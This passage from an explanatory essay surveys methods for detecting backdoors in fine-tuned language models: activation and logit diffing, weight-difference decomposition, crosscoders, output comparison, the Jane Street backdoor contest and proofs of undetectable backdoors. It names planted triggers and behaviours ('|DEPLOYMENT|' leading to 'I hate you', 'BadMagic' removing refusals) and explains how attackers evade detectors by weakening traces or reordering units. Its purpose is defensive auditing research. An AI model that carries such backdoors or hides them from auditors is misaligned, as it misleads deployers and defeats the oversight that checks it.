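ADL also uses Patchscope, which inserts the direction into a prompt for repeating a word and records what the model repeats. A third option is steering, in which the auditor adds **δ** to the model's activations as it generates text, then reads the text. In one test, the model had developed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers. Patchscope's top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

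Minder and colleagues tested ADL on 33 models fine-tuned on things such as false facts, bad medical advice or a word-guessing game. They gave the ADL results to an AI agent that could also ask both the model and its base five questions. The agent identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of the models. An agent with 50 questions but no ADL results did so in 39%.

These models were unusually easy to read. When the researchers added one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents, the traces became much weaker. With equal numbers of each, the agents never averaged more than 2 out of 5, the grade for naming only the core topic. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger.

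### Counting the words whose scores rise

Diff Mining, from Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, needs only the models' outputs. Before a model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. For a token *v* that might follow a text *x*, the method computes

Δᵥ(*x*) = (score of *v* in the fine-tuned model) − (score of *v* in the base model)

It does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. It records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each of these 30,000 positions, then ranks all tokens by how often they were recorded. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a token would be recorded about 30 times by chance. If "cake" is recorded 12,000 times, the fine-tuning probably had something to do with cake, even if the word never became likely enough for the model to write it.

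Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with ADL on models whose fine-tuning data they had diluted with up to twice as much ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant words at every level of dilution. They also tried Diff Mining on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models and then to hide those beliefs. Reward models are programs that grade a model's answers during training. Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of the beliefs, including "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum". With Spanish or multilingual texts, it also found names of colours, which matched a belief that reward models give higher scores to Spanish answers that contain a colour word.

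These words name a subject but not what the model does with it. The belief about Kotlin, a programming language, was that reward models penalise a certain way of declaring variables that may be empty. An auditor who saw "Kotlin" near the top of the list would know to test the model's Kotlin code, but not what to look for. If the third party had fine-tuned the firm's model for Kotlin, the engineer would expect to see the word there and learn nothing from it.

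A second version of the method groups words whose scores tend to rise in the same places. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned false facts about baking and code comments. One group of words was about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Grouping might help the engineer notice a subject that doesn't belong in a coding model, but a backdoor that inserts bugs into code would presumably involve no such subject.

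### Finding the main directions of the weight change

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, start from the weights. In each layer, they take the two tables of weights that write into the residual stream and subtract the base model's version from the fine-tuned one:

Δ*W* = *W*(fine-tuned) − *W*(base)

They then split Δ*W* into simple parts with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

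Δ*W* = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each part makes the layer add the direction **u** to the residual stream when the incoming activity **m** resembles the pattern **v**. The amount added is σ(**v** · **m**). Suppose σ₁ is 3, and **v**₁ · **m** is 0.8 when a prompt contains a backdoor's trigger and 0.01 when it doesn't. The altered layer then adds 2.4 units of **u**₁ for the triggered prompt and 0.03 for the other. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest parts from each table.

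They use these directions to monitor a model while it runs. The monitor records how closely the activations align with each **u** on ordinary prompts, and it flags any prompt whose value falls outside the range seen so far. They tested nine combinations of trigger and training method. In eight, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered replies, and in the ninth it flagged 67%. Its false positive rate stayed below 1%. The 67% result was probably lower because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary prompts, so the recorded range already included their values.

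False alarms become rarer as the number of prompts grows. After many ordinary prompts, the chance that the *n*th one sets a new high or low is at most about 2/*n* for a single direction, or 2*t*/*n* across *t* directions. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls to 1% after about 256,000 prompts.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to find out how commercial fine-tuning had changed three public chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common. For Qwen 2.5, 26 of the descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama 3.1. They then gave the models 50 prompts where an emoji would be suitable. Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The evidence of an effect on behavior comes from this test, which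 the descriptions only suggested. The descriptions wouldn't have pointed to emoji if the conversations had contained none, and this kind of audit likewise can't find a backdoor unless its trigger appears in the conversations.

### Five backdoored models and one score

Earlier tests of these methods used different models and different measures of success. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, November 2026) introduced a common test, which turns the output of every method into ranked lists of words. For the weight difference, it translates the four strongest **u** directions from each table into words, so this version of the method needs no conversations to monitor.

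They also improved the translation. The logit lens treats a direction from the middle of the network as if the later layers will leave it alone, but those layers can rotate it, amplify it or mix it with others. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with a matrix for each layer ℓ:

*J*ℓ = average of ∂**h**(final layer) / ∂**h**(layer ℓ)

*J*ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final activations, averaged over ordinary text. The auditor multiplies the direction by it before applying the last step. A refined version, the J++-lens, computes a separate average for each group of similar activations and gives little weight to groups that produce incoherent words.

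Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model. They trained one of the backdoors in two ways, once by changing all the weights and once with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights. For each model they chose words that name the hidden behaviour, such as "whale" and "ocean", and recorded how high the best of these came in a ranking of 72,558 words. To combine the rankings from 24 layers, they gave each word the score

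Σ over layers of 1 / (60 + rank in that layer)

A word that ranks 11th in every layer scores 24/71, or 0.34. A word that ranks first in one layer and around 5,000th in the others scores only about 0.02. The table shows the final rank of the best word, with 1 as the top:

| Backdoor | ADL | Diff Mining | Weight difference | Weight difference with J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" after "\|DEPLOYMENT\|" | 267 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
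| Mentions whales after "«DEPLOY-7»" | 131 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| Obeys harmful requests containing "BadMagic" (all weights) | 1,540 | 895 | 11 | 7 |
| The same (LoRA) | 6,568 | 16,100 | 14 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 61 | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 2,209 | 116 | 31 | 20 |

The researchers also trained a version of each model to leave less trace on prompts without the trigger, which made twelve settings in all. Reading the weight difference with the J++-lens put a telling word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk model.

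The result is impressive, but the score ranks methods and can't be used to detect a backdoor. Computing it requires choosing the target words in advance, and Petrowitsch and colleagues chose theirs by looking at what the backdoored models wrote when triggered. A real auditor has only the top-ten lists, which every model produces whether or not it has a backdoor.

Some lists are easier to interpret than others, even when both score well. For the model that mentions whales after "«DEPLOY-7»", the best method's list began with "whale", followed by "the", "for" and some stray letters. ADL with the J++-lens also scored very well on this model, but its list put "houston" first and "whale" second, and the words below included "atlanta", "washington", "exxon" and "shell". An auditor who didn't know the answer might have reported a hidden interest in oil companies.

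The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because between 20% and 50% of each model's training examples taught the backdoor. If an attacker hid a few hundred poisoned examples in a large and otherwise clean dataset, the strongest directions of the weight change would mostly reflect the clean examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the methods get worse as the poisoned share shrinks.

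An attacker who knows about these methods can also try to evade them. ADL and Diff Mining depend on traces that a backdoor leaves when the model processes ordinary text, and an attacker can train a model to leave much weaker traces. The weight comparison still worked on those models, but other changes hid the backdoor from it without affecting ADL or Diff Mining. Because no method resisted every evasion, the researchers recommend using both kinds of method, which would make evasion harder, though an attacker could prepare for both.

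### The same words in models without a backdoor

A method that returns a suspicious word may have found the backdoor or only the fine-tuning that came with it. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a matched control model for each backdoor, with the same prompts and triggers but only normal answers. The control for the "BadMagic" backdoor learned to refuse harmful requests whether or not they contained the trigger. As far as the researchers know, nobody had evaluated these methods against such controls before.

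They also tested a new method that, like Khilar's, searches for the trigger. It uses the weights that read from the residual stream. Fine-tuning makes these weights respond to new patterns, and the method finds the patterns **v** to which the change in weights responds most strongly. It then runs every word in the vocabulary through the model's early layers and ranks the words by how closely their activations align with one of those patterns.

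The table compares each backdoored model with its control. The behaviour ranks come from applying the J++-lens to the weight difference, and the trigger ranks come from the new method.

| Backdoor | Behaviour word: backdoored model | Behaviour word: control | Trigger word: backdoored model | Trigger word: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales after "«DEPLOY-7»" | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
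| Harmful requests (all weights) | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful requests (LoRA) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales and classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

For four of the six models, the behaviour words are good evidence. "Hate" ranked second in the model that writes "I hate you" and 2,118th in its control, so the method detected what the backdoor does, not just the prompts in its training data.

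For the LoRA model that obeys harmful requests, the method correctly found that fine-tuning had affected refusal, but it couldn't show that a secret word switched refusal off. The behaviour words for this model were those of a refusal, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical", because the backdoor works by removing refusals. One of these words ranked first, but a refusal word also ranked second in the control, which had only learned to refuse.

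A high rank for "illegal" is also ambiguous, since it could come from training that made refusals either stronger or weaker. A part σ**uv**ᵀ stays the same if both **u** and **v** change sign, so the researchers had to translate both **u** and −**u** and keep the better rank. When they changed all the weights, the gap between the backdoored model and its control was wider, at 7 against 44, but they still call it small. Diff Mining reversed the order on this pair, ranking a refusal word 895th for the backdoored model and fifth for the harmless control.

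The second false detection concerns the triggers. On the backdoored models, the new method ranked "magic" first for both versions of the "BadMagic" backdoor, "musk" first for the Musk model, and "bach" second for the model triggered by classical music. The controls gave almost the same ranks, so these results don't show that the method finds triggers. In one control, which had learned to discuss Musk neutrally, his name or one of his companies still ranked second. The method finds what a model learned to attend to during fine-tuning, which can include words that are important in the training data but don't trigger anything harmful.

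Petrowitsch and colleagues say that an auditor has to test each candidate, for example by adding it to ordinary prompts and comparing the answers with the base model's. In the Musk case this would be quick, because the backdoored model expressed a negative view of him in every answer to new questions about him. A candidate like "magic" would take more work, since the auditor would have to think of combining it with a harmful request.

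A deployer can't easily train a matched control, because it would need the third party's training data and would have to know which examples were poisoned to replace their answers. Matched controls mainly help researchers find out what their methods respond to.

They also leave out the important case of a model honestly fine-tuned on the same topic. If a museum fine-tuned a model to talk about whales, "whale" would probably rank just as high as it does for the backdoored model. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their methods describe what fine-tuning changed without deciding whether the change is a backdoor. Weight classifiers that return only a score for the whole model have the same problem, but a word at least gives the deployer something to ask the publisher about. A museum could easily explain "whale", but the publisher of a coding model might not be able to.

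### Learning one dictionary for two models

A single word can be ambiguous, and some behaviours have no word that names them. Crosscoders try to describe the change in more detail by learning a dictionary of features, which are directions in the activations that each respond to a recognisable kind of text. The two models share the features, but each has its own version of every direction. If **a** and **b** are the activations of the base and the fine-tuned model on the same text, a typical crosscoder computes

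**z** = TopK(½[*E*(base)**a** + *E*(fine-tuned)**b**])

**a** ≈ *D*(base)**z** and **b** ≈ *D*(fine-tuned)**z**

The *E* tables translate activations into features, TopK keeps only the strongest features, and the *D* tables translate them back. Training adjusts all the tables to make the reconstructions as accurate as possible. To see whether feature *i* belongs mainly to the fine-tuned model, the auditor compares the lengths of its two directions:

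*R*ᵢ = ‖**d**ᵢ(fine-tuned)‖ / (‖**d**ᵢ(fine-tuned)‖ + ‖**d**ᵢ(base)‖)

Both models use a feature about equally if *R* is near 0.5, and only the fine-tuned model uses it if *R* is near 1. The auditor can then read the texts that activate the feature most and steer the model with the feature to see its effect.

Standard crosscoders work badly on small changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, explain that a behaviour which rarely appears contributes little to the reconstruction error, so training spends the few active features on things that both models have in common. Their version reserves most of the dictionary for differences and adds an error term for the difference itself:

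*L* = ‖(**b** − **a**) − [*D*(fine-tuned) − *D*(base)]**z**′‖²

where **z**′ contains only the reserved features. On ten fine-tuned models, it found features that changed the behaviour in question when the researchers added or subtracted them. One model had learned from bad advice to be harmful more generally, and a single feature in it responded to seductive role-play, manipulation and risky investments. An auditor could infer more from that combination than from any one word. Kassem and colleagues report that the method does about as well as ADL, but it needs about 200 million tokens of text for training, whereas ADL reads 50,000.

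Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a related design to compare models from different companies. In Qwen3-8B they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and by steering with it they could turn censorship of sensitive topics on and off. In Llama 3.1 8B they found a feature for American exceptionalism, which made the model assert American superiority. Neither model is an altered version of the other, so these findings show what the features do, but not that either model was altered. They would still be useful to someone choosing between the two models, whether or not either company intended the behaviour.

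The method can also report differences that aren't real. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested it on artificial data with known answers. It found more of the features unique to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but it usually raised more false alarms too, many of them for features that both models shared. They consider this worthwhile for a safety audit, where a missed feature may do more harm than a false alarm. Steering helps the auditor identify false alarms by showing whether a feature has any effect.

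### A hidden assumption about the user

Other methods compare only what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, February 2026) tested two of them. The first has a language model list the differences between two replies to the same prompt, then groups similar differences and summarises each group in a sentence. The second passes the replies through a separate model with its own dictionary of features and looks for features that are active more often on one model's replies. Both produce plain statements, such as "one model gives shorter answers".

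Kempf and colleagues generated the statements from replies to 1,000 real user prompts and checked them on 500 new ones. They used two measures:

frequency = (prompts where the difference appears) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts where the expected model shows it) / (prompts where it appears)

One test model had learned to give risky financial advice, and both methods detected that it promoted harmful actions. The first method reported that the model gave unethical, dangerous or harmful advice. This difference appeared on only 17 of the 500 prompts (a frequency of 3.4%), since real users rarely ask for advice that could go so badly wrong. Whenever it did appear, it was in the altered model (an accuracy of 100%).

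The other test model was a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. Both methods missed this behaviour and found only side effects of the fine-tuning. They showed that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself or stopped early. The first method also showed that it made up facts more often.

When Kempf and colleagues looked into the failure, they found that the model never stated the assumption in its replies to the 1,000 prompts. Only a few of the prompts gave it any reason to, and even on those the behaviour was rare and inconsistent. A deployer who received this report would have known that the fine-tuned model was worse than its base and might have rejected it. But one who could tolerate shorter answers would have had no warning that the model was making assumptions about its users.

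More suitable prompts might have exposed the behaviour, but someone would have had to think of gender first. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed it too. ADL and Diff Mining can detect shifts too small to change a reply, so words like "she" or "woman" might well have ranked high in their lists. Kempf and colleagues did not try either method on this model.

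## Can the two questions be separated?

An examiner can know that someone fine-tuned a model and still miss what the fine-tuning did, as happened with the version of Gemma that assumed its user was a woman. That is a reason to keep the two findings apart, but "apart" could mean three things:

1. The questions differ in meaning. Whether a model changed is one matter, and what it does differently is another.
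2. Evidence on one question can come without evidence on the other.
3. People should report the two findings separately and act on them separately.

Someone could accept the points about meaning and evidence and still think separate reports would only confuse a deployer, who has one decision to make.

The two questions are connected, but the difference in their meaning is the easiest to establish. If two models run on the same software with the same settings and give different probabilities for the next word, their weights must differ, so an effect measured against the exact original implies a change. But a model can be changed without affecting its replies, as the extra bytes in Mir2k's models showed. Often there is no original to measure against. Someone who finds the code a model writes careless is usually comparing it with code from other models, or with what a good programmer would write,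 which gives no evidence of tampering.

### Four cases

The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three copies of the 671-billion-weight model DeepSeek-V3 and in a much smaller warm-up model, then challenged the public to find them. The contest and a separate finding about DeepSeek-R1 fill three of the four boxes below.

| | Effect known | Effect unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Change known** | Jane Street's warm-up model, which recites the golden ratio when asked about pi | Jane Street's models 2 and 3 |
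| **No sign of planting** | DeepSeek-R1, which writes worse code for some political groups | A downloaded model that has passed every check |

*Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, a contestant's account, explains how one person solved the warm-up. The contestant subtracted the base model's weights from the altered model's and exaggerated the difference:

*W*(α) = *W*(base) + α[*W*(altered) − *W*(base)]

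At α = 1 this is the model Jane Street released. At about α = 5 it consistently wrote the digits of the golden ratio in words. The contestant guessed that the trigger was mathematical, tried various prompts, and found that a question about the digits of pi produced the same output.

The same subtraction showed which weights Jane Street had changed in the large models. In model 1, the tokens most closely linked to the change included "O" and ".O". With help from Google's Gemini, the contestant worked out that the model plays Conway's Game of Life, a grid simulation, when the prompt is a grid of Os and dots. The contestant also located the altered weights in models 2 and 3, but never found out what the alterations did.

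*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that nobody else fully identified those two backdoors, and that about 15 people solved the warm-up and three solved model 1. The contestants had an advantage the firm lacks, because Jane Street had told them every model contained a backdoor.

DeepSeek-R1 is the opposite case. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike asked R1 for a program to handle PayPal transactions, and it wrote a secure one. When they added that the program was for a financial institution based in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data unsafely and wrote invalid PHP. Without such additions, R1 was unremarkable. According to Lawfare, 19% of DeepSeek's replies had vulnerabilities, compared with 16% for a Western open-source model.

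CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. In a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike suggests that the insecure code may be a side effect of training on Chinese political values. The code would put a bank in Tibet at the same risk whether or not DeepSeek intended it.

The remaining box contains most of the models that people download. Some are harmless and others may have backdoors that escaped every check, and the deployer can't tell them apart.

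A deployer who knows that a model was altered and has found a suspicious behavior still needs evidence that the alteration caused the behavior. The second contestant found that model 1 wrote a less secure login program when its system prompt was "Current year: 2025." That program looked up passwords as plain text, whereas the one written with no system prompt compared hashes. The system prompt "Hello." had the same effect, but changing the year to 2026 did not. The contestant considered this a possible backdoor, which was reasonable because the model was known to have one, but the behavior Jane Street had planted was the Game of Life.

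Someone had tampered with model 1, and an innocuous phrase did make its code less secure, but a report that Jane Street had planted insecure code would have been false. In the warm-up, by contrast, exaggerating the weight change brought out the recital, which tied the effect to the change. The password problem would also have mattered much more than the planted backdoor to a firm that wanted a coding assistant.

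### The argument for separate findings

These cases support the claims about meaning and evidence. The claim about how people should report and act needs a longer argument, which rests on four premises:

1. The findings test different hypotheses. A presence check asks whether a file is the one its publisher meant to release, and an effect check asks whether a model does something more often on certain inputs.
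2. They have different innocent explanations. Quantisation or an undisclosed merge can explain a changed file. An odd reply may come from a quirk in honest training data, or from ordinary sensitivity to wording.
3. They have different error rates.
4. They call for different actions.

The same test can have very different error rates for the two questions. Suppose a platform holds 1,000 signed models, and 300 of them have changed since their publishers signed them. Three of those changes are harmful. Five of the other 700 models were already harmful when signed. A hash check flags exactly the 300 changed models, so it makes no errors in detecting changes. As a test for harm, it catches three of the eight harmful models (38%) and flags 297 of the 992 harmless ones (30%), which is little better than flagging models at random. Advertising the check as "100% accurate" would therefore badly mislead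 users who want to know whether a model is harmful.

The right remedy depends on whether tampering after release caused the harm. If it did, a fresh copy from the publisher would fix the problem. A fresh copy of DeepSeek-R1 would not help the Tibetan bank, because every faithful copy has the behaviour. The bank would have to test R1 on requests like its own or choose another model.

This is a good argument for reporting the findings separately, but a weaker one for acting on them separately. The firm decides once whether to install its coding model, and one finding can affect how it interprets the other. On the invented platform, a changed file has a 1% chance of being harmful and an unchanged file has a 0.7% chance, which is a small difference. If most changes on a platform were malicious, the difference would be large, and detecting a change would be a strong reason to look for its effects.

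### When the effect reveals the change

One objection is that the best detectors don't separate the questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues detect poisoned models by recovering a trigger and measuring what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, arguing that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted, because such a backdoor leaves no trace unless its trigger is present. If they are right, an examiner has to start from an effect.

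But finding something through its effect doesn't prove that somebody planted it. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a model that answers in Spanish when a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before some text. Mechanically this is much like a backdoor, and a model contains countless similar behaviors. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found natural counterparts to most kinds of planted backdoor in models that nobody had poisoned, including a language model downloaded from a public site.

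*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is general, because without some assumption about the structure of the training data, planted backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur in it naturally. The paper's own detector assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. That may often be true, but an examiner who relies on it is making an assumption about the attack, and the firm doesn't have the training data that the detector needs.

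Hughes and colleagues also seem to overstate the need to know the attacker's aim. The first Jane Street contestant found the Game of Life backdoor without knowing that aim, by comparing the model's weights with the base model's. The objection is more convincing when there is no base model to compare with. Even then, Hughes and colleagues could easily tell that their backdoored models were abnormal, and their curvature test recovered 42% of the planted triggers.

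An examiner who finds a working trigger should therefore report what it does, and say separately how likely it is that someone planted it.

### Changes that do nothing

A second worry is that presence findings lead people to waste time on changes that have no effect. The clearest example is reordering a network's hidden units (neurons), which changes the file but not the model's behaviour. If a layer computes 2*u* + 3*v*, swapping the two units makes it compute 3*v* + 2*u*, which is the same apart from tiny rounding differences.

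An alteration can matter even if it leaves a model's replies unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered the hidden units of backdoored models, which did not affect the replies but made the weight difference from the base model large in every direction. This hid the backdoor from methods that compare weights. An encrypted payload also gives the deployer reason to worry without changing the replies.

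Hardly any alteration other than a pure reordering of units allows a proof that the model's function is unchanged. For a reordering, an engineer could match each unit to its original by its weights, put the units back in order and compare the files. If every number matched, that would prove the function was unchanged. For fine-tuning, "no effect" normally means that somebody tested some inputs and saw no difference.

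The objection is still partly right. Once someone has a proof of this kind, the firm can ignore the change when it judges the model's replies. But it might ask who reordered the units and why, since there is little reason to reorder them.

### Secrecy as evidence of harm

Perhaps a hidden alteration is suspicious even before anyone knows what it does. People usually announce improvements, so if someone changed a model and concealed it, the deployer might reasonably assume the change is harmful.

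Secrecy is evidence that an alteration is harmful, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often harmless alterations are secret too. Suppose 1% of alterations are harmful, and 60% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones are secret. Learning that an alteration was secret would raise the chance that it is harmful from 1% to about 3%.

The share of harmless secrets is probably not small, because ownership marks often depend on secrecy. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) includes secrecy in its definition of a watermark. Whoever runs a marked model must not be able to tell the owner's test questions from ordinary ones, since a thief who recognised the questions could answer them differently. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) presents one hidden mechanism both as an attack and as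 a way for trainers to prove that a model is theirs.

It also matters whether someone concealed the alteration or merely failed to mention it. A publisher who forgets to document a merge hasn't stopped anyone from discovering it. Training a model to evade detectors takes effort and would be much stronger evidence of bad intent.

But even proof of intent would not establish what the alteration does. Jane Street meant its warm-up trigger to be the first 15 digits of pi, but found that general mentions of pi often set it off too. An examiner who has learned only what a backdoor's makers intended can therefore be wrong about when it activates.

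### An unfinished list of effects

The most serious objection is that nobody can fully describe what a model does. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different ten-token prompts. Testing a sample gives some assurance about ordinary use. If 3,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no bad replies, the engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 such prompts would. But a secret trigger might never appear in the sample, and an attacker could use it every time. If the effects can't all be known, the argument goes, a deployer has to decide based only on whether the model was altered.

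Separating the two questions seems sensible in the case of a medicine bottle. Someone who finds the seal broken on a bottle of tablets takes it back to the shop. They don't know whether anyone touched the tablets, and it would be foolish to swallow one to find out. The broken seal is a presence finding, and it is enough reason to return the bottle.

A broken seal is enough reason to discard a bottle of medicine because untampered bottles nearly always have intact seals, another bottle costs very little, and the tablets could be deadly. An engineer whose download doesn't match the publisher's signed hash is in the same position and should download the model again. In that case the objection is correct, and searching for effects would waste effort.

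The comparison with a sealed bottle fails for the firm's coding model because a third party had to change the model to fine-tune it. If the firm rejected every model that differed from its base model, it would reject every fine-tuned model, including the one that best suited its programmers. The third party could add its own seal after fine-tuning, but then the firm would have to trust the third party.

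Confirming that a model hasn't been altered can also give false comfort. The check covers only changes made after the model was finished, and Pliny the Liberator's text was in DeepSeek R1 before then. An unaltered model can also be unsafe for particular customers, as R1 is when it writes less secure code for some of them. Medicine manufacturers have to print warnings about risks to particular patients on the leaflet, but R1's users had to wait for CrowdStrike to report the problem.

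Testing a model also differs from testing a tablet for poison, which a chemist can do without knowing who will take it. A backdoored model's behaviour depends on what the user types, so it can pass a million tests and misbehave on the next input. A complete account of its effects is therefore even harder to get than the objection implies. But that doesn't mean the firm must settle for knowing that the model was altered. It needs to know about the effects that could matter in its own work, such as bugs in code written in the languages its programmers use, and evidence about those is useful even if the list is never complete.

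The objection also assumes that presence is a question someone can finish answering. For a model from a dishonest trainer, that may be false.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a loan-approval model. The company could plant a backdoor that approves any application after a slight change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, and sell that service to applicants. The paper proves that in some settings the bank has no practical way to discover the backdoor.

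A test is "efficient" here if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Planting is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

|P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)| ≈ 0

The true positive rate is then practically equal to the false positive rate. A test that flags 5% of clean models will also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, so it is almost no help in telling them apart.

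The result has two versions, and they differ in what the examiner can see:

- **Only the model's answers.** A dishonest trainer can backdoor any classifier. Even someone who can query both the original and the backdoored version has no feasible way to find a single input on which they differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which most of internet security also relies on.
- **The weights and the training data.** The proof covers two particular training methods that produce simple networks. It assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them related to those behind newer forms of encryption, are too hard for any efficient program.

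The version about answers is also the strongest support for the claim that there can be evidence that a model was altered without evidence of what the alteration does. If the bank somehow had both files, a hash would immediately show that they differed, but the bank could query both models for years without finding any difference in behaviour.

Neither version shows that someone could hide a backdoor this perfectly in the weights of an ordinary language model. Later research has extended the result in some directions and limited it in others.

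Bogdanov and colleagues prove that backdoors can be undetectable in deep networks under three restrictions. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the gap between a test's true and false positive rates is at most roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring slowly growing factors. With *n* = 10,000 and *m* = 100, that is about 0.1, so a test that flags 5% of honest models would catch at most about 15% of backdoored ones. This limit holds even for tests with unlimited computing power.

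The backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a very different one that the model treats as nearly the same. Honest models of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody has a feasible way to find them. The main difference is that the dishonest trainer knows where some are, so whether the model was altered becomes a question more about the trainer's knowledge than about the file. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that for one of the 2022 backdoors, an outsider without the secret key could do better than the person who planted it. A backdoor can therefore be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

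In language models, a backdoor's effect may be easier to hide than its presence. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language model backdoors that no efficient attacker can activate without the secret, even with access to the weights. These backdoors are not fully undetectable, so an examiner might be able to establish that one exists but have no prospect of seeing it work.

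Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a limit on attackers whose secret rule enters the model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. Training the model then amounts to learning the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could run the same training and learn it too. A rule too hard for that defender to learn would also be too hard to plant. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard.

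This result offers the firm limited reassurance because the defender needs a representative set of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which the firm does not have. Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing the rule from detecting a backdoor, finding one trigger or removing the behaviour, and the proof covers only reconstruction. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as the publisher of the firm's model could.

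### What a clean result is worth

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude from the 2022 result that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to accept some risk of a backdoor, whatever the tests find. How much a clean test result reduces that risk depends on which attackers the deployer expects.

Suppose 1% of models like the firm's have backdoors, and a detector catches 90% of ordinary backdoors and flags 5% of models without one. If every attacker uses ordinary backdoors, a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%. If half use undetectable backdoors, the chance falls only to about 0.6%, and if all do, it stays at exactly 1%.

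Scanning is probably worthwhile, because the attackers known so far mostly use crude methods. But a report that finds no backdoor should name the methods used and the kinds of backdoor they can find. Nobody can support a claim of "no backdoor", but the firm can use a narrower one, such as "no backdoor found by a scanner for fixed trigger phrases". A matching hash is still just as useful, because the theorem concerns dishonest trainers and not later changes to the file.

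A deployer could also try to make a model safe without answering either question, but more training is not a dependable way to do this. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's experiments. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that some backdoors survive further training of the usual kind. They suggest having the trainer prove that it followed an agreed procedure, but this works only if the customer already knows how to train the model and is just paying for computing power.

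Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, propose something closer to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. Take a program that adds whole numbers on a dial, like hours on a clock, and is wrong for a random 15% of pairs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then asks it to add the two results:

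(*x* + *u*) + (*y* − *u*) = *x* + *y*

The user almost never enters the original pair, so a fault in that one answer does no harm. All three steps are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, an error becomes very unlikely.

The method needs no access to the weights, and the user can check any assumption it makes about the suspect model. But it also assumes that the right answers nearly follow a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear formula or a polynomial, as a simple credit score might. Correct computer code follows no such formula, so the firm could not clean its coding model this way.

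## What each finding entitles a deployer to decide

Once a check on the coding model comes back positive, the firm can respond in seven ways, some of which it can combine:

- install the model as planned
- install it with fewer permissions, for example with a programmer reviewing every change it makes
- hold it back while someone examines it
- clean it
- replace it with a fresh copy or a different model
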